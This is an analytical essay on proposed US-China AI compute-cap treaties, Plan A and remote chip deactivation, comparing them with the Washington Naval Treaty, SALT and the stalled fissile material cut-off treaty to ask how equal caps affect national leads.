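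As the last column shows, a large data centre could cross the cap in a few hours and repeat GPT-4's training run in a weekend, so enforcement would have to be quick. The agreement leaves clusters of sixteen H100s alone because they would need two years to reach the cap. Superintelligence would presumably take much more compute than the cap allows, so crossing it would not bring immediate disaster. Scher and colleagues chose to keep existing chips and rely on inspectors, but they concede that this may leave too little time to respond to a violation. Destroying the chips could extend that time to a decade or more, but people would lose the services that now run on them.

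### Two governments or one vote each

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, governs the 2025 agreement. Both members must agree on any new policy, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. They appoint that body's director, who can act alone to change the caps in an emergency, but the change lasts only 30 days unless the council approves it. The council can also amend the agreement. Other parties can recommend amendments but cannot vote on any.

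Scher and colleagues say this reflects "underlying geopolitical realities". No agreement could work without the two countries that lead in AI, and each would want a veto over changes that affected its security. A small council can also act quickly, which matters if a new training method suddenly makes the cap too high. Scher and colleagues leave the choice of any further members to negotiation. For China, this is a very good answer to the complaint about exclusion, because it would have half the control from the beginning, whereas Amodei's September plan brought it in at the third step.

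Countries such as India, Brazil and France would have less control over the cap than the United States and China. A French company training a medium-sized model would need written permission from an American and a Chinese official, while no French official would have any say over a run in California. The technical body would also pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing. The rules prohibit copying or leaking a developer's data, but the two governments entitled to the inspectors' reports would also be the two with the most to gain from foreign trade secrets.

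The council's voting rule also protects its members from inspection. A challenge inspection, meaning a visit to a suspected secret site within 24 hours, needs the agreement of the whole council. The draft does not suspend a member's vote when the site is its own, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. India would have no vote on an inspection in Bangalore, though it could object to individual inspectors. If either leading power cheated, the other would have to rely on its own spies and satellites, and then on sanctions or force. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to run independent verification, but the formal procedure seems to have the least power over the two states most able to build superintelligence.

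*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* proposes a more equal version with the same three compute limits. It appears on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Every party has one vote in a conference that sets overall policy. The council has 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the Security Council and ten for countries elected by region. Most decisions, including inspections and lasting changes to the caps, need only a majority, and no country has a veto. A developer applies to an international agency instead of two governments, and if the agency does not respond within 30 days, the application is approved. The agency keeps the details of declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation.

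Most trailing states would prefer this version, but it would be harder to get through the US Senate because a majority of foreign governments could lower the cap on American companies or send inspectors into their data centres. China might dislike it too, despite its appeals to the Global South, because it would go from half the control to one seat in fifteen and lose the power to stop an inspection on its territory.

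### Who could switch off the chips

The 2025 agreement lists remote deactivation among the ways to verify how members use their chips. With the right hardware, the Executive Council could disable a cluster if inspectors could not confirm how it was being used. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States and China could each block a decision to disable their own clusters. Any other member could lose the use of its chips through a decision it had no part in. A hospital or bank that ran its software on those chips would lose the use of them too.

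Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options they left out of the draft. The two powers could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Chips could require a licence that several countries had to renew, or members could move important data centres to third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the agreement. Each option would make cheating or leaving less attractive.

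Mutual switches would come closest to equality between the United States and China, because neither could exempt itself. But the United States has many times as much compute, so it would have more to lose if China or a hacker used China's switch. An American president would have to trust the switch's security as much as China's intentions. Most other countries would gain nothing, since their chips would already depend on a council controlled by the United States and China.

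## Does an identical cap freeze the hierarchy or erase the lead?

Critics raise opposite objections to identical caps. Xin Qiang fears that limits on AI would lock in the American advantage, while Trump and Johnson fear that they would erase it. Each could be right about some caps, because the effect depends mainly on how the cap compares with the training runs the leader and the follower have already done.

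### Where the cap sits

Suppose the leader's largest run used 4 × 10^26 FLOP, the follower's used 10^26, and both countries' largest runs grow fivefold a year. (These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates for the United States and China.) The follower needs four times its present compute to match the leader's run, which takes

ln 4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.86 years, or about ten months.

At the slower growth rate of 3.7 times a year that Belfield's figures imply, it would take nearly 13 months. The table shows what four caps would do if both countries kept their existing models.

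| Cap (FLOP) | Leader can keep growing for | Follower can keep growing for | Leader's final advantage in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | No time | No time | Fourfold |
| 2 × 10^26 | No time | 5 months | Twofold |
| 4 × 10^26 | No time | 10 months | None |
| 10^28 | 2 years | 2 years 10 months | None |

The treaty drafts set the lowest cap, which would stop both countries on the same day. Its effect on their ranking depends on whether they can keep their existing models. Scher and colleagues would let them, which would freeze the ranking, as Xin complains. Miotti would make them withdraw those models, which would bring both countries down to the cap and erase the lead, as Trump complains.

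The freeze in the hierarchy would be temporary. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a new model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match the follower's old model after about four years and the leader's after five and a half. The research limits that Scher and colleagues propose would make the ranking last longer.

A cap at the leader's level, 4 × 10^26 FLOP, stops only the leader at first. The follower keeps growing for ten months until it reaches the cap and has to stop too. This is in effect a leader-first rule, even though the same limit applies to everyone. An American president who had rejected staggered start dates would be accepting nearly the same outcome.

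With a cap of 10^28 FLOP, neither country has to change anything for two years. The leader reaches the cap ten months before the follower. Its lead eventually disappears, as it does with the cap at the leader's level, but those ten months come when models are far more capable, and a temporary lead might by then be enough to do lasting damage. Washington would find this cap the easiest to accept, but it does the least for safety, and Beijing could reasonably question its purpose.

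The effect of a cap can also change during negotiations. If the talks took ten months, the follower would have reached 4 × 10^26 FLOP and the leader 1.6 × 10^27. A cap chosen to let the follower catch up would then freeze a fourfold gap, which gives the leader a reason to negotiate slowly. The parties could instead set the cap at the size of the leader's largest run on the day they sign, but then the leader would have a reason to finish a very large run just before signing.

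### What the same cap leaves unequal

Two countries that train at the same cap may still have very different AI industries. A training cap limits the size of each run but not the number of runs. At the chip speed used in the earlier examples, 100,000 chips would take 116 days to finish a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. A country with a million chips could do ten such runs at once, try a different recipe in each, and keep the best model.

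The Carnegie Endowment reported in June that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil as of May 2025. It considers this lead fragile because American builders face limited grid capacity, slow permits and political opposition, while China is mobilising to close the gap. But a cap on training would not move any chips already installed.

Companies also use those chips to run models for customers. With ten times as many chips, a country could run ten times as many copies of the same model, or let each copy work longer on a problem. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, estimates that frontier companies use perhaps half of their compute for research and training. A leader that reached the cap could move much of that half to serving paying customers. It would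 stop making larger models but might earn more from its existing ones, and it could spend the money on more chips.

The cap also lets the leader keep its better methods. If those methods are a year ahead, and a year of progress cuts the compute needed to reach a given level of performance to a third, the leader's model at the cap will perform like a follower's model with three times the compute. The leader would lose some of that advantage quickly, since a new architecture can spread through a paper or a conversation. Large collections of training tasks and software written for one company's hardware are harder to copy.

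Researchers matter more under a cap, because better methods become the main way to improve a model. Many of the best researchers work in the United States, including most of the Chinese-born researchers in the group that Qian cites. But Astral Codex Ten expects China to be better at putting AI into factories and robots, and a cap would give Chinese manufacturers more time to use that strength before a better American model came along.

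### Chip controls alongside an equal cap

The example assumed that the follower's compute would grow as fast as the leader's, which American export controls aim to prevent. With the cap at the leader's level, the follower catches up in ten months if its largest runs grow fivefold a year, in 15 months if they triple and in two years if they double. If they stop growing, it never catches up. The treaty would therefore allow China to draw level, but the United States would keep some control over when.

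How much this matters depends on how high the cap is. A developer could train a model at 10^24 FLOP in about a month on 1,000 chips, and the controls cannot keep China below that. A run of 10^28 FLOP would take nearly three million chips about 100 days. With a cap that high, chip supply might be China's real limit for some years, while the treaty would be the only legal limit on American companies.

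Chinese negotiators could fairly say that their country faced both the cap and the controls, while the United States faced only the cap. American negotiators would reply that if the treaty failed, a rival with more chips could race ahead sooner. Anthropic's *2028* paper describes the American task as largely one of not squandering an advantage and not making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. This is a coherent reason to keep the controls, but the combined arrangement would be unequal even under a very low cap, because the controls would still affect how many copies of a model each country could run.

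Kokotajlo objects to the present controls on more practical grounds, because they lead to smuggling. If Beijing does not know where all the chips in China are, it cannot prove to Washington that none of them are in a secret project, even if it sincerely wants a deal. He told 80,000 Hours that the controls have probably made cooperation less likely, and that he would either repeal them or enforce them properly.

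A treaty could connect the two issues by allowing more chip sales to China as inspectors accounted for the chips already there. Washington would get better information, and Beijing would get a way out of the controls that did not depend on American goodwill. Beijing would still have to let inspectors in before the new chips arrived.

### Countries with no frontier developer

China gains from a cap at the leader's level because its companies can reach that level. A country with 1,000 advanced chips would need more than 30 years to complete a training run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. For that country, the ten months in the example mean only that two foreign countries will have the best models instead of one.

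That could still be worth something. Two suppliers may compete on price, and a government that distrusts one can buy from the other. If Chinese companies kept releasing open-weight models up to the cap, anyone with enough chips could run a model trained with as much compute as the leader's best. A treaty that also restricted open weights, perhaps to stop criminals from removing the safeguards, would remove most of that benefit.

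A low cap appeals to these countries because they could afford to reach it. A thousand H100s cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, so a university consortium in Brazil or a medium-sized company in India could train a new model as large as the law allowed anyone to train. If the United States and China also had to withdraw their larger models, countries would be more equal in AI than they are now. If the two were allowed to keep those models, the law would forbid other countries to build what they already had. Critics of the nuclear powers have for decades made a similar complaint about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

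A country with no developer may also care less about its own rank than about how far the leader gets ahead. Kokotajlo thinks people in Britain, India and Russia should be terrified of America being the only country with superintelligence, because American companies could take their jobs and the American military could defeat their armed forces. On that view, even a cap that froze the ranking would be better for them than a race. The argument is reasonable, but a government that acted on it would be accepting a permanent disadvantage to avoid a larger one that has not happened yet.

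### Plan A

The cap in the example lets the follower catch up as a side effect. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July, makes catching up one of its aims. The project calls the proposal Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains the steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. The project estimates that they could find about 98.5 per cent of these. The chips go into data centres that both countries' auditors can inspect. Companies then keep developing AI under a capability ceiling, which the two governments raise at the same rate and the same time.

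They stop raising it in the mid-2030s, when models are about as capable as the best human experts. Developers keep these models in heavily guarded data centres and set them to work on making more capable AI safe. In the scenario, this work succeeds by about 2040. If it had failed, the pause could have continued indefinitely, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) point out in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo.

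The project asks for a delay of roughly ten years rather than 50, mostly because of the risk of cheating and collapse. Arms control agreements tend to break down. A secret project that used the missing 1.5 per cent of chips might need a little over a decade to build something decisive. And as methods improve, someone could eventually train a dangerous model on hardware too small for inspectors to find. Kokotajlo would adjust the length as evidence came in, extending the pause if the safety research went badly.

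A rule the project calls total research transparency lets other countries catch up. Developers would have to publish how they train their models, including the algorithms and up-to-date logs of the research on their computers. They would keep the models' weights (the trained parameters) secret to stop anyone from copying a model and removing its safeguards, and they would keep customers' conversations private. Outsiders could then check whether a company was training a model to favour its owner, and foreign governments could see whether a rival was breaking the rules. A rival's engineers could also use the published methods.

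A training cap equalises the compute in each run but leaves the methods unequal. Plan A does nearly the reverse. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms, which he called a serious concession to China, but keep its lead in compute. The scenario's deal guarantees the compute lead in return for that concession.

Washington would give up less in this trade than it appears to, if Kokotajlo is right about espionage. He assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American AI companies, although he gives no evidence and says that little about the subject is public. If so, the United States would be giving up something it was already losing, while keeping its advantage in compute, which is hard to steal. But Beijing would be agreeing in writing to a guaranteed American advantage, an unusually explicit form of the lock-in that Xin objected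 to.

Publishing everything would also weaken companies' incentive to look for better methods, since their competitors would get the results at once. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage because it wants most progress to come from adding chips, which governments can count and, if necessary, destroy, whereas nobody can take back an idea. But publication might also encourage research, because many scientists like to publish and well-funded companies would have to let them. According to a commenter on the project's announcement, one of its members found this argument compelling when he heard it on a podcast, and agreed that slowing research would depend mainly on regulation.

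Other countries join later. *Introducing Plan A* describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in exchange for data centres on their territory, access to the models and a share of the wealth. Kokotajlo, by contrast, expects the United States and China to consult other governments from the start and to bring most major countries into a consortium within a year or two, but he admits that the scenario is vague about how much power each would have. An Indian developer would get the world's best methods for free, but it would still need chips, and two foreign governments would control the supply.

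### Terms that suit one capital and not the other

The first two common criticisms of Plan A that the blogger Zvi lists in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* are that America would never do it and that China would never do it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the two refusals are connected. Plan A appeals to Beijing because it offers algorithms, time to catch up and a place near the frontier, the terms Washington is least likely to accept. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment enforced by technology. Inspections cannot help if no division of the benefits is acceptable to both governments.

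Friedman also doubts that fear would change the Chinese position as much as the project hopes. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they controlled to stronger AI in an international consortium. Publishing research and admitting auditors would expose sensitive work, constrain the military and weaken the Party's control. He also thinks the scenario gives the American president powers that belong to Congress, the courts and the companies that own the data centres.

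Kokotajlo's main reply is that the terms are negotiable. The project has no strong view on who should concede what, and anyone who finds the deal too generous to China can ask for more in return. He also thinks each government's interests could change. Chinese leaders probably believe now that time is on their side, but they might want a deal if an accident frightened them, or if they concluded that their shortage of compute would keep them behind until the United States had superintelligence. He thinks the United States is less likely to want a deal, because the country in the lead can always tell itself that things are going well.

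One difficulty with this reply is that the United States has the least reason to help China just when China decides it cannot catch up. A deal then would require American leaders to fear their own AI or what a desperate rival might do. Both are possible, and Kokotajlo mentions war and domestic dictatorship as further reasons for Americans to want an agreement. But Friedman is right that the scenario assumes the change of heart that everything else depends on.

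Friedman does not show that acceptable terms are impossible, however. His argument works best if the lead is a single thing that one country keeps or the other gains. Plan A divides it into methods and compute, which the two governments may value differently, and that gives negotiators something to exchange. Friedman's own, more modest alternative would start with crisis hotlines, shared tests for the most dangerous capabilities, limited access to declared civilian data centres and some conditional relief from export controls.

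Friedman reports that individual authors give the project's plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, while Kokotajlo put the range at 5 to 20 per cent in the interview. Kokotajlo would now put domestic regulation first, and suggests making frontier companies use 80 per cent of their compute for customers and 20 per cent for research and training. He has not worked out the details, but guesses that this would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent and let China catch up only a little.

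### Who would settle a dispute?

Another criticism concerns what happens after both countries sign. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A describes in detail how governments would watch each other's computers and could destroy them, but proposes no procedure for deciding what the computers may do.

The critic uses an example from the scenario itself. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, which would let a model learn new skills while in use. The technique would be very valuable, but it would also undermine the existing safety checks, which examine a model before its release. Because the research is public, everyone notices quickly and an argument begins. The outcome depends on what most countries think, weighted by their bargaining power.

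If the argument fails, the last resort is what the project calls mutually assured compute destruction. Each country could disable the other's new data centres, either by withholding codes that the chips need to keep working or because the buildings are on vulnerable foreign soil, with Mongolia suggested for the American centres and Canada for the Chinese ones. A government would want to know what steps came between a diplomatic protest and the loss of a large part of its economy. Experts would also disagree about whether a training method was dangerous, whereas nuclear deterrence at least rests on an event that radar can detect.

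Kokotajlo accepts much of the description. He told 80,000 Hours that in a case like this the two governments would "have to yell at each other a bit", and might then turn to tariffs or other ordinary pressure. Destroying the data centres should have such serious consequences that nobody would do it over a trade dispute. He compares the arrangement to the constant contact between American and Soviet staffs during the Second World War, when the two countries cooperated without trusting each other. He has also said he would gladly adopt a better decision procedure if somebody designed one, and that publication and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even without it.

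That may be true for the United States and China, which would have plenty of bargaining power under any arrangement, but it is less convincing for other countries. The treaty drafts with formal councils disagree about who should vote, but a small country can at least read them to find out whether it would have a vote. Under Plan A, its influence would depend on what it could offer or threaten. Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could threaten quite a lot because they supply essential parts of the chip industry. He expects them to bargain hard over access, exemptions and security. Mongolia might get a share of the data centres it hosted. A country with neither factories nor suitable land would have little to bargain with.

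### Would the American lead survive?

Readers of the scenario have repeatedly asked whether the United States would be giving up its lead. One told the AI Futures Project that if everyone had to stop at the level of today's best American model, China would still catch up, and published research would keep anyone from pulling ahead again. If the deal then collapsed, the reader added, dozens of laboratories might be able to build superintelligence instead of one or two. Another reader, commenting on the group's site, argued that slowing America down could itself be a goal for China, which could sign the deal, run a secret project and benefit from the slowdown even if the project failed.

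The project's reply is mostly about secret programmes. In its scenario, a hidden Chinese programme has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The declared data centres have the equivalent of about 200 million and use roughly half of them for research, so the secret programme has about 0.5% as much research compute as its open competitors. Its researchers can read their competitors' published methods but lack the chips to make full use of them. The authors expect better monitoring and reliable lie detectors to rule out such a programme by 2040.

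This answers the fear of cheating fairly well, if inspectors can find nearly all the chips. Friedman notes that the project's own assessment lists much of the necessary verification work as not started or behind schedule. That answer also does not address open collapse, which is at least as important because, by Friedman's account, the authors see a 48 per cent chance that the deal would break down or become seriously impaired within ten years.

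If the deal collapses, Plan A calls for destroying the data centres built since it began, so that both countries return to roughly the number of chips they had before. That would restore the American advantage in compute but not in methods, because every laboratory in the world would have spent years reading the American ones. When the race restarted, rivals would be closer to the United States than they are now, and Gan's model suggests that more evenly matched rivals have less time to respond when one of them breaks away.

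## What happened when earlier treaties set equal or fixed ceilings?

Plan A would write an American advantage in compute into a treaty. In 1922, the five largest naval powers signed a treaty that ranked their fleets in a similar way, with the United States and Britain at the top. Japan gave notice twelve years later that it was leaving. Cold War negotiators eventually allowed both sides the same number of missiles and bombers, but only once the two forces were about the same size. A proposed treaty to ban every country from making more material for nuclear bombs has been stuck for three decades because some countries already have far more of it than others.

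### A ranking measured in tons

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, lighter battlecruisers. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three navies scrap 66 finished or partly built capital ships. France and Italy also joined the resulting treaty. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Lennart Finke, who studies how an AI agreement might end, considers the treaty a relevant precedent because it put numerical limits on technology that nobody had yet developed.

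The *Treaty Between the Five Powers Concerning the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1922), as reproduced by The World and Japan, listed by name the ships that each country could keep and required it to dispose of the rest. Under Article III, the parties also abandoned their building programmes. Each country could replace its ships as they aged, up to a fixed total.

| Country | Tonnage it could keep at first | Ceiling for replacements | Ceiling as a share of the American one |
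|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 500,650 | 525,000 | 100% |
| British Empire | 580,450 | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 221,170 | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 182,800 | 175,000 | 33% |

Hughes based the ratios on the fleets existing in 1921, giving credit for partly built ships. His formula therefore preserved the existing ranking, and the US Senate probably would not have approved anything else.

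Japan's naval staff wanted 70 per cent of American tonnage rather than 60. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half ships of the largest size allowed, but the staff reckoned that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack Japan would need to be 1.5 times as strong as the defender. A 70 per cent limit would keep the American fleet below that threshold, at 1.43 times the size of Japan's, while a 60 per cent limit would put it above, at 1.67 times. *From Mahan to Pearl Harbor* (2006), by the historian Sadao Asada, describes how Japanese officers came to treat this calculation as a creed. Vice Admiral Katō Kanji, its chief believer at the conference, took the lower figure as a personal defeat.

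The head of the delegation, Navy Minister Katō Tomosaburō (no relation), thought that Japan could not win a building race against American industry. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, he saw that a limit on Japan's fleet would also shrink the American one. He accepted 60 per cent in return for two concessions. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted scrapped, and the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications or naval bases in much of the western Pacific, including Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong. Without a strong base within reach of Japan, the larger American fleet was much less of a threat. Hughes knew how far he could push because American codebreakers were reading the delegation's instructions from Tokyo.

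France also disliked its ranking, particularly being level with Italy. It accepted the limit on capital ships but refused any limit on smaller ones.

### Did the ratio destroy the treaty?

The battleship race stopped after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Neither the United States nor Japan laid down a new capital ship until 1937, and Britain built only the two that the treaty specifically allowed. In 1930 the parties met in London and agreed to extend the expiring pause on replacements through 1936, with an exception for France and Italy (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

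Some of the competition moved to other types of ship. Until 1930, countries could build any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons each, and the large navies built dozens. Carrier tonnage was capped, but according to the U.S. Navy's history of the treaty, most of it was unused, while the battleship allowance was nearly full. Each country could turn two unfinished capital ships into carriers. Japan converted the *Kaga* and the *Akagi*, and both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

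Katō Kanji's side lost again in 1930, when Japan accepted a ceiling for heavy cruisers of 60 per cent of the American one. The United States had agreed to build slowly enough to leave Japan near 70 per cent until 1936, but the formal 60 per cent limit caused outrage. Prime Minister Hamaguchi had overruled the naval staff to get the treaty. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died of the wound the following year. Over the next few years the navy forced out most of the senior officers who had supported the limits.

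In 1934 Japan asked for a "common upper limit", an identical cap on total tonnage for Japan, Britain and the United States. The two leaders, Britain and the United States, refused. Britain had an empire to defend on several oceans and the United States had two coasts, so with equal totals Japan would have had the strongest fleet in the western Pacific. Japan gave the required two years' notice to leave the Washington Naval Treaty on 29 December 1934, and the treaty lapsed for all its members at the end of 1936.

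Historians who blame the ratio have a good case. It was a single number that newspapers could print and officers could resent, so opponents of the treaty had a grievance they didn't need to explain. A list of ships without an obvious proportion might have lasted better. But by 1934 Japan had invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and a government determined to dominate China would have wanted to be free of any limit that Washington could also accept. The navy was not really seeking parity either. In the autumn of 1934, while Japan's diplomats were asking for a common limit, the navy's designers began work on the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons when the treaty allowed 35,000.

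Robert Gordon Kaufman argues in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era* (1990) that the treaties restrained the democracies more than Japan, since Congress would not pay for all the ships the United States was allowed. Emily Goldman's view in *Sunken Treaties* (1994) is more favorable. She gives much of the credit for the early success to the political agreements on China and the Pacific that the powers signed alongside the naval treaty, and Japan broke those agreements first.

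The ratio probably shortened the treaty's life, but it probably wasn't the main reason the treaty ended. The fourteen years without a battleship race were far longer than most proposals for AI require. Still, a Chinese leader who signed Plan A would give his own military leaders a number to campaign against.

### Unequal missiles in 1972

Fixed ceilings returned with the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each side had missiles on land (ICBMs) and in submarines (SLBMs) that could reach the other's cities. In January 1964, when the United States had several times as many missiles as the Soviet Union, President Johnson proposed a freeze on strategic forces, and the Soviet Union refused. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more launchers than the United States and was still building them, and both sides accepted a freeze.

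The interim agreement of May 1972 stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from starting new ICBM silos for five years. It limited submarine missiles to those in service or under construction, plus some replacements for old ones. The resulting numbers were far from equal, according to the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of* (2021), which reprints the text with a commentary.

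| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| SLBM launchers, 1972 | 656 | 740 |
| Total frozen in 1972 | 1,710 | about 2,358 |
| Ceiling agreed in 1974, including heavy bombers | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Missiles with several warheads, ceiling agreed in 1974 | 1,320 | 1,320 |
| Actual missiles and heavy bombers, June 1979 | 2,283 | 2,504 |

President Nixon could accept 38 per cent more Soviet missiles because the agreement left out weapons in which the United States was ahead. It didn't cover bombers, of which the Americans had several times as many, or MIRVs, the separately aimed warheads that let one missile hit several targets. The United States had been installing MIRVs since 1970, and the Soviet Union had not yet tested one. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from that month, adds that the United States could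 not have matched Soviet missile-building before 1978 anyway.

This did not satisfy Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who distrusted the policy of easing tension with Moscow. He proposed amending the resolution approving the agreement to ask the president to seek a future treaty that "would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to" the Soviet limits. The Senate adopted the amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 14 September 1972, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*. An article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) quotes his reply to the claim that better American technology made up for the gap. "You cannot freeze technology," he said, adding that in a permanent treaty technology could not stand in for numbers.

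Jackson's demand for equality was easy to vote for, but it was vague. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, collected Jackson's speeches from that summer in *The Jackson Amendment* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009). On 3 August Jackson wanted both countries to have the same number of land and sea missiles. A week later he wanted equal numbers of launchers, with an allowance for throw-weight (the load a missile can carry), where the Soviet Union led. By September he was counting bombers too. Krepon thinks the vagueness was deliberate, because it let Jackson judge whether the next treaty was equal.

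### Equal numbers at Vladivostok

President Ford met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, near Vladivostok in November 1974. Brezhnev had suggested limits until 1985 of 2,400 missiles and bombers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States, on the grounds that Britain and France had missile submarines. Kissinger, the secretary of state, prepared a briefing for Ford, which survives as an attachment to Sonnenfeldt's *Memorandum From the Counselor of the Department of State*. The briefing says that a limit of 2,200 would have "virtually no effect on our weapons programs" in the near term. Kissinger thought the main problems were "the appearance of inequality" and the principle of counting allied forces.

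The American record of the talks, the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, is unusually frank about this. Kissinger told Brezhnev that on strategic grounds he would personally prefer unequal numbers, with more launchers for the Soviet side and more MIRVs for the American. To fill a quota of 2,400 the United States would have to keep old bombers and submarines that it had little use for. Ford agreed on the substance but said that Congress and the public would not stand for it, and that an unequal deal might bring in a president less committed to good relations. (He later remembered Kissinger differently. In a passage of his memoirs quoted by the Ford Presidential Library, it is Kissinger who tells him to "hang tough" for equal numbers. Kissinger may have been flattering Brezhnev, or Ford may have tidied up the story.)

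Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, replied that Soviet citizens could ask awkward questions too, because American bombers and submarines were stationed around Europe and French and British weapons were aimed only at the Soviet Union. Ford offered to give up a submarine base at Rota, Spain, during the 1980s. Brezhnev then proposed 2,400 launchers and 1,320 MIRVed missiles for each country. The *Aide-Mémoire* that Kissinger handed to the Soviet ambassador on 10 December, published by the Office of the Historian, records these figures as limits until the end of 1985, with each side free to choose its own mix.

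Equality was possible partly because the two forces were already close in size. When the governments exchanged official figures in 1979, the Soviet total was only about 10 per cent larger than the American one, so a common ceiling required the Soviet Union to scrap some old weapons and the United States to scrap none. The choice of what to count also helped. Counting only missiles would have left the United States hundreds behind, but including heavy bombers brought the totals close together. If the negotiators had counted warheads instead, the United States would have been far ahead.

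The MIRV ceiling is the closest thing in this history to an AI cap set at the leader's level. In 1974 the United States had a long lead and the Soviet Union had barely begun. The limit of 1,320 was chosen to fit American plans for new missiles. Kissinger told Brezhnev that it would let him draw level by 1985, and that people in Washington would criticise it for that reason. Kissinger could defend it because he expected the Soviet Union to catch up regardless. His briefing paper put Soviet capacity well above 1,320, so without a ceiling the Soviet Union might have passed the United States. An American president who believed the same about Chinese AI would have a similar reason to sign a cap, but a president who believed that chip controls would keep China behind for good would not.

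Ford told reporters on 2 December 1974 that equality was "the only basis on which an agreement was possible" (White House, *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States*, 1974). Asked about throw-weight, which the deal left unequal, he answered that the United States could build bigger missiles if it wanted to. Jackson's new complaint, shared by other critics, was that the ceiling of 2,400 was too high, and he wanted Congress to send the agreement back, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past. Kissinger retorted that Congress should in that case vote up to $10 billion for the build-up needed to persuade the Russians to go lower.

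The full treaty, SALT II, took until June 1979. It let the Soviet Union keep about 300 of its heaviest missiles and allowed the United States none. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), an opponent says that the treaty "only appears to be equal" and fails Jackson's test. The Senate never voted on it, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. President Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed, but he kept to its limits until 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987).

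Equal ceilings on launchers did not stop the arms race in warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union put more warheads on each missile, and by the mid-1980s each had thousands more than in 1972. The negotiators had chosen to limit launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside each missile. A training cap would likewise not cover the methods developers use.

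### The treaty that Pakistan blocks

Nuclear weapons need fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. In December 1993 the United Nations General Assembly called for a "non-discriminatory" treaty, known as the fissile material cut-off treaty, to ban producing this material for weapons. The rule would be the same for every country, and countries could keep the material they had already made unless negotiators decided otherwise.

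The United States, Russia, Britain and France stopped producing fissile material for weapons long ago and have said so. China is thought to have stopped around 1990 but has never formally promised to, and its new reactors could produce more plutonium. India and Pakistan are still producing. The ban would therefore require almost no change from the countries with the largest stocks. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, puts Russia's stock of highly enriched uranium at well over 600 tonnes and Pakistan's at around five.

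Pakistan's main concern is India. The two have similar numbers of warheads, but India also has several tonnes of plutonium that international inspectors do not monitor, taken from the spent fuel of its power stations. India says this is a reserve for future reactors, but Pakistan counts it as potential bomb material. The disparity became harder for Pakistan to accept in 2008, when the main exporters of nuclear technology exempted India from their usual rules and let it import uranium. India could then use foreign uranium in its power stations and keep its own for weapons. Pakistani diplomats say a cut-off signed after that would make their country's disadvantage permanent. They want a treaty that also reduces existing stocks, and they leave the word "cut-off" out of its name.

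Pakistan can hold up the treaty by itself because the 65 countries in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where the talks take place, decide everything by consensus. In 1995 a Canadian ambassador, Gerald Shannon, worked around the dispute over stocks with a mandate that mentioned only production but left any delegation free to raise stocks once negotiations began. A committee met for a few weeks in 1998 and achieved nothing. In May 2009 the Conference, with Pakistan's consent, adopted a work programme that included the treaty. Pakistan then objected to the arrangements for carrying out the programme and has refused to let negotiations start since. Expert groups have met outside the Conference to sketch possible terms, and in 2024 Japan gathered a dozen governments into a group of "friends" of the treaty. The Conference finished its 2025 session without starting negotiations.

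Critics point out that the delay has suited Pakistan well. Outside estimates of its arsenal have roughly doubled since 2009, to about 170 warheads, and it has added reactors that make plutonium. Its complaint about stocks may be partly a cover for building up its own. The complaint could still be sincere, because a country that expected a ban to freeze it in second place would also build up its stocks while it could. Pakistan is not the only obstacle. China spent several years linking the ban to the issue of weapons in space, and in 2004 the United States announced that nobody could verify such a ban effectively. Some diplomats suspect that other governments privately welcome Pakistan's veto.

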